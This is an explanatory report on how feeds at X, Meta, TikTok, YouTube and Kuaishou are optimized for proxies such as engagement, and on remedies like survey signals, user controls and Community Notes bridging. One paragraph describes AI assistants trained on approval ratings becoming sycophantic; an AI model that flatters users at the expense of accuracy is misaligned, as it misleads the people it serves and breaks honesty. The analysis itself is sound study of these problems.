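# Remedies for AI products that are optimized for proxies such as engagement and approval

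## How products are optimized toward proxies, and where a remedy can act

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the few posts, videos or products that one person will see. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all use one to fill their main feeds. These companies want outcomes that nobody can measure at the moment of ranking, such as users finding the service worthwhile and still using it a year later. Engineers therefore tune the system to increase a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the desired outcome, such as clicks or minutes watched. Critics, users and some of the engineers complain that the proxies and the outcomes have diverged, and they have proposed fixes that range from new ranking signals to legal duties to disclose and audit.

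Two proxies recur throughout the field. *Engagement* is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time watched. *Retention* is whether users keep coming back, usually counted as daily or monthly active users. Both definitions follow *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a daylong workshop with 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute. Companies pursue engagement mostly to increase retention. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*, executives would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention. Retention is still a proxy, since people can return to a service every day and regret the time they spend there.

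Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a service. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months, and their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, caution that the comparison group gets the full production ranking, which includes many terms besides engagement. The figures therefore cannot isolate the effect of the engagement predictions. Still, they explain why few companies would accept switching the ranking off as a remedy.

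### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its feed is the easiest to describe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts they don't. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each post. Filters run before and after the ranking to remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. Finally, the system adds advertisements and other modules among the ranked posts.

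The models produce a whole list of probabilities for every post, one for a like, one for a reply and so on, while a feed needs a single order. The *value function* is the formula that combines the predictions into one score. Its core is typically a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives it. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the forecasting task of predicting reactions from the judgement about how much each reaction is worth, which sets the weights. More accurate predictions cannot correct badly chosen weights.

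Suppose a platform ranks two posts, giving clicks a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 5. Post A scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.80 and post B scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.40, so A ranks first. The platform then asks a sample of users how satisfied they were with what they saw, trains a model to predict their answers, and adds that prediction to the formula with a weight of 2.

| | Predicted click | Predicted comment | Predicted satisfaction | Score without satisfaction | Score with satisfaction |
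|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

The order flips, although the posts and their forecasts have not changed. The tipping point is a satisfaction weight of 1, where both posts score 1.20. Knowing that a platform uses a new signal therefore tells us little unless we also know its weight. With a weight of 0.5, the platform could truthfully announce that it ranks by satisfaction, and A would still come first.

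X's own weights became public on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quote, 4 for following the author and 20 for sharing the post by copying its link. The negative weights are far larger in size, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, as X explained the next day to correct some readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

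Because the terms are added together, any reaction can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. Under the August weights, ten extra percentage points of predicted likes add as much to a post's score as one extra point of predicted replies, so a post that nobody wants to discuss can still climb on likes alone. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. The rates change over time. X's published weight for a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and is 5 now, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in an analysis of the 2023 release that platforms change their weights often. The institute also welcomed the apparent absence of any prediction of how long a user pauses on a post, since that signal favours material people stare at without wanting it, but the 2026 model does predict long viewing.

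### Four meanings of "the platform maximizes X"

Companies use A/B tests to decide whether a new weight, or any other change, goes live. They give the change to a random group of users and compare that group with another that didn't get it. A metric used in this comparison can influence the product even if it isn't in the value function. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective.

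| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Whether a team or the whole company is meeting its goals | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
| Holdback objective | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months helped, judged against a holdout group that did not get its new features | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
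| Launch objective | Whether one feature ships, usually after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function objective | Which item ranks above which for one user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A claim such as "the platform maximizes watch time" means something different in each row. In the value function, it means that videos with more predicted minutes rank higher. As a launch objective, it means that engineers ship whatever raises minutes in a two-week test, which could be a redesigned play button. As a holdback objective, it means that a team has to show that users who received half a year of its changes watch more than users who received none. A topline goal is even looser, because executives can meet it by signing up new users without changing the ranking.

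The levels can also conflict. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A company that required every launch to raise watch time within two weeks would presumably have dropped the change, even if its topline goal was watch time. Executives might prefer to set the weights directly by their effect on long-run retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate that effect. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but differences between users bias them in ways that analysts cannot credibly correct.

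A company can drop its topline goals for time spent and still rank videos by predicted watch time, or ship features because they raise it. A 2026 dispute about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, concerned only the topline goals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified at a trial over claims that Instagram and YouTube are addictive by design. He said that Meta had given up its goals for time spent and now focuses on utility, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, which Fortune (2026) covered in March, he dated the shift to "sometime during 2017 and beyond". The plaintiff's lawyer at the trial produced a 2022 document with "milestones" under which average daily time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for Instagram's success against competitors, according to KQ2,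 and Daily Journal reports that he disputed the claims about those benchmarks.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes for the measure. Clicks are a fair sign of interest until a feed selects for them. Then articles with exaggerated headlines rise along with the interesting ones, and publishers notice and write more exaggerated headlines.

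Zuckerberg said in 2018 that the closer a post comes to the limit of what the rules allow, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. The researchers surveyed each user on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in two of the user's feeds against the answers. One feed held posts from accounts the user followed, and the other was the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is good evidence of a gap between what people react to and what they say they care about, but weaker evidence of harm, since the researchers acknowledge that a feed that only echoed its reader's values would also have faults.

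How badly a proxy fails depends partly on *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly a process selects for high values of its metric. A feed that shows only the top twenty of its 1,700 candidate posts applies a lot of pressure, whereas choosing posts at random would apply none. Posts that are more engaging than they are good are likely to be concentrated in those twenty. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 is consistent with this. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, surveyed users called an above-average share "bad for the world" and a below-average share "good for the world". The analysis describes a correlation and does not establish that stronger selection caused it. Pressure also builds up outside the value function when a company runs hundreds of A/B tests and keeps the variants that most increase sessions per user.

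An AI assistant trained on user ratings is optimized in a similar way. People mark answers with a thumbs-up or choose the better of two, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict those judgements. A training algorithm then adjusts the assistant to earn higher predicted scores. The reward model plays the role of the value function, and approval is the proxy for being helped. Since people tend to like agreement, optimizing for approval can produce *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The problem is worse for an assistant than for a feed in one respect, because training on ratings shapes the answer itself, while a feed can only choose among posts that someone has written.

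### Where a remedy can act

The most direct remedies change the signal. They add something else to the value function, such as predicted survey answers or approval from people who usually disagree with each other, or they remove a term that does damage. Facebook removed one in 2021, when it stopped ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares. The rest of the system stays the same, so it optimizes for the new signal as hard as it did for the old one.

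A remedy can limit how strongly a product optimizes for a signal without changing the signal itself. X does this in a small way, giving up some predicted engagement for variety. According to Antipov, X multiplies the score of each further post by the same author in a feed by a factor that decays by half each time, down to a floor of 0.25, and later rearranges posts so that adjacent ones differ more.

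Changing the time span of measurement acts on the launch and holdback levels. A company can run its tests for months instead of weeks, keep a holdout group for years, or search for short-run measures that predict long-run outcomes. YouTube's tabloid videos show why this can reverse a decision even when the goal stays the same. Interface changes, such as hidden like counts, break reminders, time limits, and a "see less of this" button, alter what users do and therefore the data on which the models train.

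The remaining remedies change what outsiders can see. X's releases show that disclosure can be partial. A release earlier in 2026 showed that a block counts against a post and a reply counts in its favour, but not how strongly, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains. The August release supplied the weights. X still withholds the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, arguing that spammers would exploit them, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the 2025 code, points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release lacks. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the least open to inspection. Outsiders also cannot confirm that published code is the code that runs. Disclosure does not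 change how posts are ranked by itself, and its effect depends on how regulators, researchers or executives embarrassed by it respond.

The useful test of each remedy is whether a company deployed it and what changed when it did. Much of the literature doesn't include such a test. Li and Gao, for instance, rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts that link to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. A gate that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced that extra exposure with no loss of engagement. The gate would be easy to build and the reasoning behind it is sound, but the users in the experiment were simulated, and real ones might start writing angry replies.

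## Surveys and stated preferences as ranking signals

A feed that ranks by predicted clicks or minutes relies on *revealed preference*, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want. A *stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. To rank by stated preference, platforms usually use *item-level surveys*, in which they ask a sample of users about one item they have just seen and predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2024 already used such surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) lists surveys among the ways a platform could serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations" instead of their impulses.

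### How behaviour can mislead a platform

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a model of scrolling in which the user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. While the reflective side is interested, it gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side responds only to the item on the screen. With probability p, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content, it carries the user on to the next item whether or not the reflective side wants to leave.

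A session therefore has a stretch that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an overrun of p/(1 − p) items that only cost time:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user's reflective side keeps them off the platform altogether. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily harder to stop consuming.

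| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engineers who watched only session length would see steady success and then a sudden collapse. They couldn't have predicted the collapse from their data, because better content also lengthens sessions. If p stays at zero and q rises to about 0.93, the session also runs to 14 items, but the user gains 14 from it instead of 6.

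The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the failure comes from how it interprets their behaviour, and changing the business model would not fix it. But in another of the paper's examples, items that are harder to stop consuming are also more valuable, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. A platform needs evidence besides engagement to tell these cases apart, and a survey could supply it. The model cannot show how often engagement is a poor guide to benefit. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos might dispute.

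### What can go wrong with the answers

People may describe the tastes they would like to have instead of the ones they do have. Because of this risk, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a news feed for a fictional person instead of for themselves in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). The participants' feeds were of higher quality than one that maximized engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. But designing an ideal feed for somebody else is very different from reading it every evening. The study also excluded four volunteers who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so it can't show how common the gap is.

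Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Participants at the 2024 workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. A YouTube survey from 2018 had one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that ended in "absolutely outstanding". A company can exploit the effect of wording by trying different questions until an innocuous one supports a demotion it already wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

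People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) report in *USM* that more active TikTok users are more likely to answer the platform's surveys. They add that some people may answer at random, a problem they leave for future work. Engagement data has a similar bias, since a small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments. A survey at least starts from a random sample, which also makes it harder to game. Aspirational answers are probably the hardest problem to fix, because reweighting respondents cannot remove a bias that most of them share.

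### From one answer to a ranking signal

A platform first has to choose which video views to ask users about. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta employees, argues that clicks and likes are too noisy and sparse to rank on alone. Its survey question appeared at random points in a video feed, so people also rated videos they had skipped. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, waits until a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point before asking for a rating. Kuaishou's engineers want ratings from people who have seen the video, but this rule gives them little information about videos that people swipe away at once.

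The platform then asks a single question, and most people don't answer it. Kuaishou attaches its survey to about 0.5% of views and gets answers to fewer than 2% of those surveys, or less than one answer per 10,000 views.

To correct for non-response, TikTok estimates how likely each user was to answer and weights each answer by one divided by that probability. For example, a platform might show its survey question 1,000 times to heavy users and 1,000 times to casual users. If the heavy users give 100 answers, 80 of them positive, and the casual users give 10, 4 of them positive, the raw satisfaction rate is 84 out of 110, or 76%. Weighting counts each heavy user's answer 10 times and each casual user's answer 100 times, which lowers the rate to 60%.

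TikTok's engineers found that this correction helped most where answers were rarest. They measured the chance that their model would give a higher dislike score to a video the user disliked than to one the user didn't. The correction raised that chance from 71% to 86% in the quarter of cases where a reply was least likely, and from 74% to 77% overall. However, the weights can correct only for traits that the platform records, and in those records someone who ignores surveys because she is fed up with the app may look much like someone who is busy.

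Platforms then train a model to predict how every user would answer the survey about every candidate video. Meta described one for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, in January 2026. Each day Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and trains its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model on the replies. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of events such as likes. This makes efficient use of scarce survey answers, but the resulting "survey" signal is partly a new combination of the old engagement signals. The predictions can also be weak. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

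In the last step, the prediction enters the value function. TikTok gives each possible answer a weighted term, which it adds to its scores for likes, follows and so on. Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted a video's score only when the predicted chance of a favourable answer was fairly high or fairly low. The video got a fixed boost if the chance was above 0.76, and a penalty that grew as the chance fell below 0.38.

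Kuaishou's system, EASQ, uses survey answers to adjust its main prediction instead of adding a separate survey term. In ordinary training, the few survey answers would have little influence compared with clicks and watch times, so the engineers gave the survey data its own small set of parameters inside the ranking model. They then train the model to favor videos that users called satisfying, with a method that AI developers also use to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Even if Kuaishou published its ranking weights, no number among them would show how much satisfaction counts.

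### What the companies' own tests found

| Company and question | Test | Ratings and complaints | Engagement and return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels: does this video match your interests? | Over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou: are you satisfied with this video? | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic, two usage scenarios | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53%, dissatisfied −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46%, seven-day retention measure +0.04% in both |
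| Meta, *Retentive Relevance*: how likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 14 days | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36% | Sessions per user +0.03%, like rate +0.17% |
| TikTok: did you like this video, and is it suitable for TikTok? | Figures after launch | "Inappropriate" answers −2.06%, reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% | Long-term retention +0.01%, from one upgrade of the model |

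All of these figures come from the companies, and none of the tests measured well-being. Meta reported in its announcement of UTIS that retention improved, but did not give the size of the improvement, the length of the test, or any margin of error. The rise in high ratings is also less impressive than it looks, because Meta trained the system to predict those ratings.

UTIS predicts users' interests more accurately than the rules it replaced. Users agreed with 63.2% of the matches it identified, up from 48.3% under the old rules, though they still judged more than a third to be wrong. The share of truly matching videos that the system identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

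Engagement rose in Meta's and Kuaishou's tests, which makes the surveys easy for a company to adopt, but the increase doesn't show whether users benefited. Li and colleagues take the longer time in Kuaishou's app as a sign of sustained value to users. A seven-day test is too short to establish that, and in the potato-chip model a longer session may or may not mean that users are better off. Kuaishou also asks its question while the video is playing, to capture the immediate experience, so the survey would miss any regret that comes later.

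The Retentive Relevance study is the most informative of the four because it compared survey questions. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta asked three questions in 18 countries, collecting roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each from separate samples. A model using only behavioural and demographic data correctly predicted whether a user would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding answers to "How likely or unlikely are you to return…?" raised this to 83%, while adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

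Meta built UTIS on the interest question. Both results could hold, since answers can fail to improve a forecast and a feed ranked by them can still bring people back. But they show how little one can assume about a signal just because it comes from a survey. The winning question also has a weakness, because it asks people to forecast their behaviour. Someone who opens the app every night and wishes she didn't could honestly choose "very likely". The answers are stated preferences in form, but they predict retention, the company's usual proxy.

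It had a tiny effect on actual visits, raising sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish long-run value with certainty. (Their paper labels the changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but percentages are more likely for a count such as sessions.) The study still adds some evidence, because in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers raises retention. The drop in complaints is larger and better established.

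YouTube has used such surveys for longer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company asks a sample of viewers what they thought of a video, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in ranking. A 2019 paper on its recommender described these "satisfaction objectives". The public statements Cunningham and colleagues collected explain the method but don't report any measured effect of the surveys on viewers.

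An internal Facebook test in 2020 provides better evidence that a survey can improve something other than its own score. For 15 days, Facebook included predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when it ranked political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, although Facebook had not asked those users about misinformation.

### An independent audit of Twitter

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but they can ask its users about the posts it picks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person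 followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, how partisan it was and whether its author attacked the other political side, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, measured across the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. For political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.75. Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so this is fairly direct evidence that users' behaviour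 diverged from their stated preferences.

The researchers then built a feed from the answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Anger, sadness and anxiety were lower than with Twitter's selection, and happiness was higher. The feed was less partisan and contained fewer attacks on political opponents.

Nearly all of the political improvement came from people voting down tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the new feed didn't significantly change how readers felt about either group. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore make a feed calmer by making it more one-sided.

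Milli and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. When tweets tied on stated preference, they ranked the less hostile one higher instead of breaking the tie at random. This sharply reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. The method works because the answers "yes", "no" and "indifferent" produce many ties, but it adds a value judgement that the users hadn't made.

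It is unclear how far the side effect would carry over to a real platform. The researchers preregistered the comparison with the chronological feed, but the stated-preference feed was exploratory. It drew on about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and few of them may have been civil tweets from political opponents. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion, found instead that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove that preference.

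### User controls and written instructions

Users can state preferences without a survey through *user controls*, which are buttons or settings that affect future ranking or visibility, such as "see less like this", a block, a muted word or the choice of a chronological feed. Controls reflect people's wishes more directly than predicted survey answers do, but few people use them. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at most a few per cent of users used controls other than following accounts. Twitter researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Prompts and more visible buttons can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research on controls, note that users often struggle with them and don't understand how their actions shape the feed.

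A rarely used control can still benefit all users if the platform learns from the feedback it collects. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the share that they said led to useful political discussion rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. These figures come from an internal analysis, and people who click the X are not a random sample of users. Some users also report or block posts to reduce an opponent's reach, so several platforms cap or normalize such signals.

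Some workshop participants expected generative AI to make controls more attractive by letting people describe the feed they want in their own words. They also noted that people who rarely press a button may not write out instructions either, and that the AI would need detailed information about each post to follow them.

Even a clear instruction leaves trade-offs undecided. When participants in Kim and colleagues' study built their feeds, they wanted trustworthy and diverse news, but they balanced it against relevant and entertaining posts and considered the fictional person's social relationships. A user who asks for "more reliable news" hasn't said how much entertainment they would give up for it, so somebody still has to turn the request into weights.

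## Bridging in Community Notes: the algorithm and its record

Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference can make a feed more one-sided. *Bridging-based ranking* instead favours items valued by people who usually disagree with each other, so a post gains little from appealing to only one side. Ovadya (2022) argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that ranking by engagement rewards "conflict creators over bridge builders", and that politicians and journalists adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. He wanted platforms to reverse this incentive. Facebook, for example, could promote posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive subjects.

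Bridging rewards approval from both camps, whereas in a majority vote a large camp can outvote a small one. It also differs from showing people diverse content. A platform could fill half of a feed with posts from the reader's political opponents without checking whether anyone on the reader's side found them worthwhile, and many of those posts might be insults. Bridging does not favour centrist opinions as such, because a post can take a firm position and still earn respect from people who reject it, while a bland compromise may impress nobody. Approval from both camps is still a proxy, since Ovadya's goal is a less divided society.

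The largest live test of bridging is Community Notes on X, which uses it to select notes rather than rank a feed. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note under the post only if the ratings meet its standard. Twitter launched the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and at first it chose the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of who gave them. Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Twitter therefore replaced the count with a bridging algorithm.

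### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as a sum:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term, μ, is the average across all ratings. The rater's intercept, iᵤ, is high for someone who rates most notes helpful, which keeps generous raters from inflating a note's score. The rater's factor, fᵤ, represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note's factor, fₙ, represents the viewpoint the note appeals to. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The note's intercept, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for shared viewpoints. X uses this number as the note's helpfulness score.

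The algorithm receives no labels marking raters as left or right. It estimates all the intercepts and factors together, choosing the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative rater factors go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns. A single factor can represent only one divide, so agreement between young and old raters, for instance, gives a note no extra credit unless the ratings split by age.

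Suppose the average rating is 0.3 and all rater intercepts are 0. Of 100 raters, 80 have a factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. If everyone in the larger camp rates note A helpful and everyone in the smaller camp rates it not helpful, the model has to satisfy two equations:

0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

The solution for note A is an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5. The intercept is below the 0.40 threshold X used when Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, so the note would stay hidden. The table compares note A with three other notes.

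| Note | Average rating, camp of 80 | Average rating, camp of 20 | Average, all raters | Note intercept | Note factor | Displayed at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | No |

A majority vote would rank A above C, but the algorithm displays C and hides A. Note D appeals equally to both camps, but the algorithm doesn't display it because neither camp finds it more than somewhat helpful.

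The example leaves out *regularization*, a penalty that pulls each note's intercept toward zero. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty stays constant while the evidence grows with every rating, so notes with few ratings get lower scores. If the penalty had the weight of five ratings, note B would score 0.7 × 4/9, or 0.31, after two helpful ratings from each camp. After five from each camp, it would score 0.7 × 10/15, or 0.47, and X would display it. The numbers in X's system differ, but a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X also holds back any note whose early ratings split sharply between the camps, even if most were positive, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

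Meta has also adopted the idea, ending third-party fact-checking in the United States and introducing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the same basic requirement, that people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's sister company SpaceXAI, say TikTok and YouTube have adopted it too. X publishes its scoring code, notes and ratings, so outsiders have been able to study its version closely.

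### What a displayed note does to a post

Twitter ran an early randomized test and found that people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the post, according to the research review by Mohammadi and colleagues. Outside researchers can't assign notes at random, so they have to estimate how a post would have done without one. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Slaughter and colleagues built this estimate, called a *synthetic control*, from posts that had no note, and found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Renault and colleagues found a drop of nearly 50% in reposts and more than 30% in replies and quotes, while Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues put the average reduction in spread at 62%.

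Notes also lead people to delete their posts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike except that only the first had a visible note. The odds that the author deleted the post were 103% higher with a visible note (99% confidence interval 80% to 130%). If 10% of such posts would have been deleted anyway, a note would raise that to about 18%.

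*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) estimated that once a note is visible, anger in replies rises by 13.2% and positive sentiment falls by 9.7%. Readers may be angry at the person who misled them, which wouldn't be a failure of the note. But selecting notes for agreement between camps evidently doesn't guarantee a calmer conversation. Notes also do little to reduce an author's following, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite one study in which authors with small followings often gained followers after receiving a note.

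### Few notes appear, and many come late

The reductions in reposts begin only when a note appears. Renault and colleagues found that publication took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. A note that halves the remaining spread would then reduce the total by only about 10%. Another study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that X had attached only 13.5% of helpful notes by the time a post reached its half-life. Two more, by Chuai and colleagues and by Bak-Coleman, concluded that such delays limit the program's overall effect.

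Most proposed notes never appear. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' data, 227,702 contributors wrote about 1.6 million notes on a million posts between January 2021 and January 2025. X displayed 8.3% of the notes, and 87.7% remained at "needs more ratings". Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever received a visible one. The most annotated post, Donald Trump's mugshot of August 2023, attracted 90 notes, none of which had earned "helpful" status.

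Published figures for the delay vary partly because a few very slow notes pull up the average. Mohammadi and colleagues found an average of 26 hours. In the R Street Institute's data for September 2025 to March 2026, the average time from writing a note to its first verdict was 21 to 22 hours, but the median was about 6. A tenth of the notes that received a verdict waited roughly 45 hours or more. Replies are much faster. One study found that 99.3% of misleading posts had received a debunking reply within two hours, though those replies had not been filtered for agreement between camps.

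The supply of volunteers also became a problem. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote at least one note a month during 2024, and that the number declined through most of 2025. The top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes. The monthly number of notes fell from 120,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 in May, according to NBC News figures reported by Gizmodo. X responded to complaints about speed by piloting a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. X had already begun using AI to address the shortage of writers.

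### AI-written notes

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can connect their own systems, which propose notes but cannot rate them. A new AI writer must pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes, including checks for working links and abusive language. X then sets the writer's daily limit based on how its earlier notes fared. A writer with a net success rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

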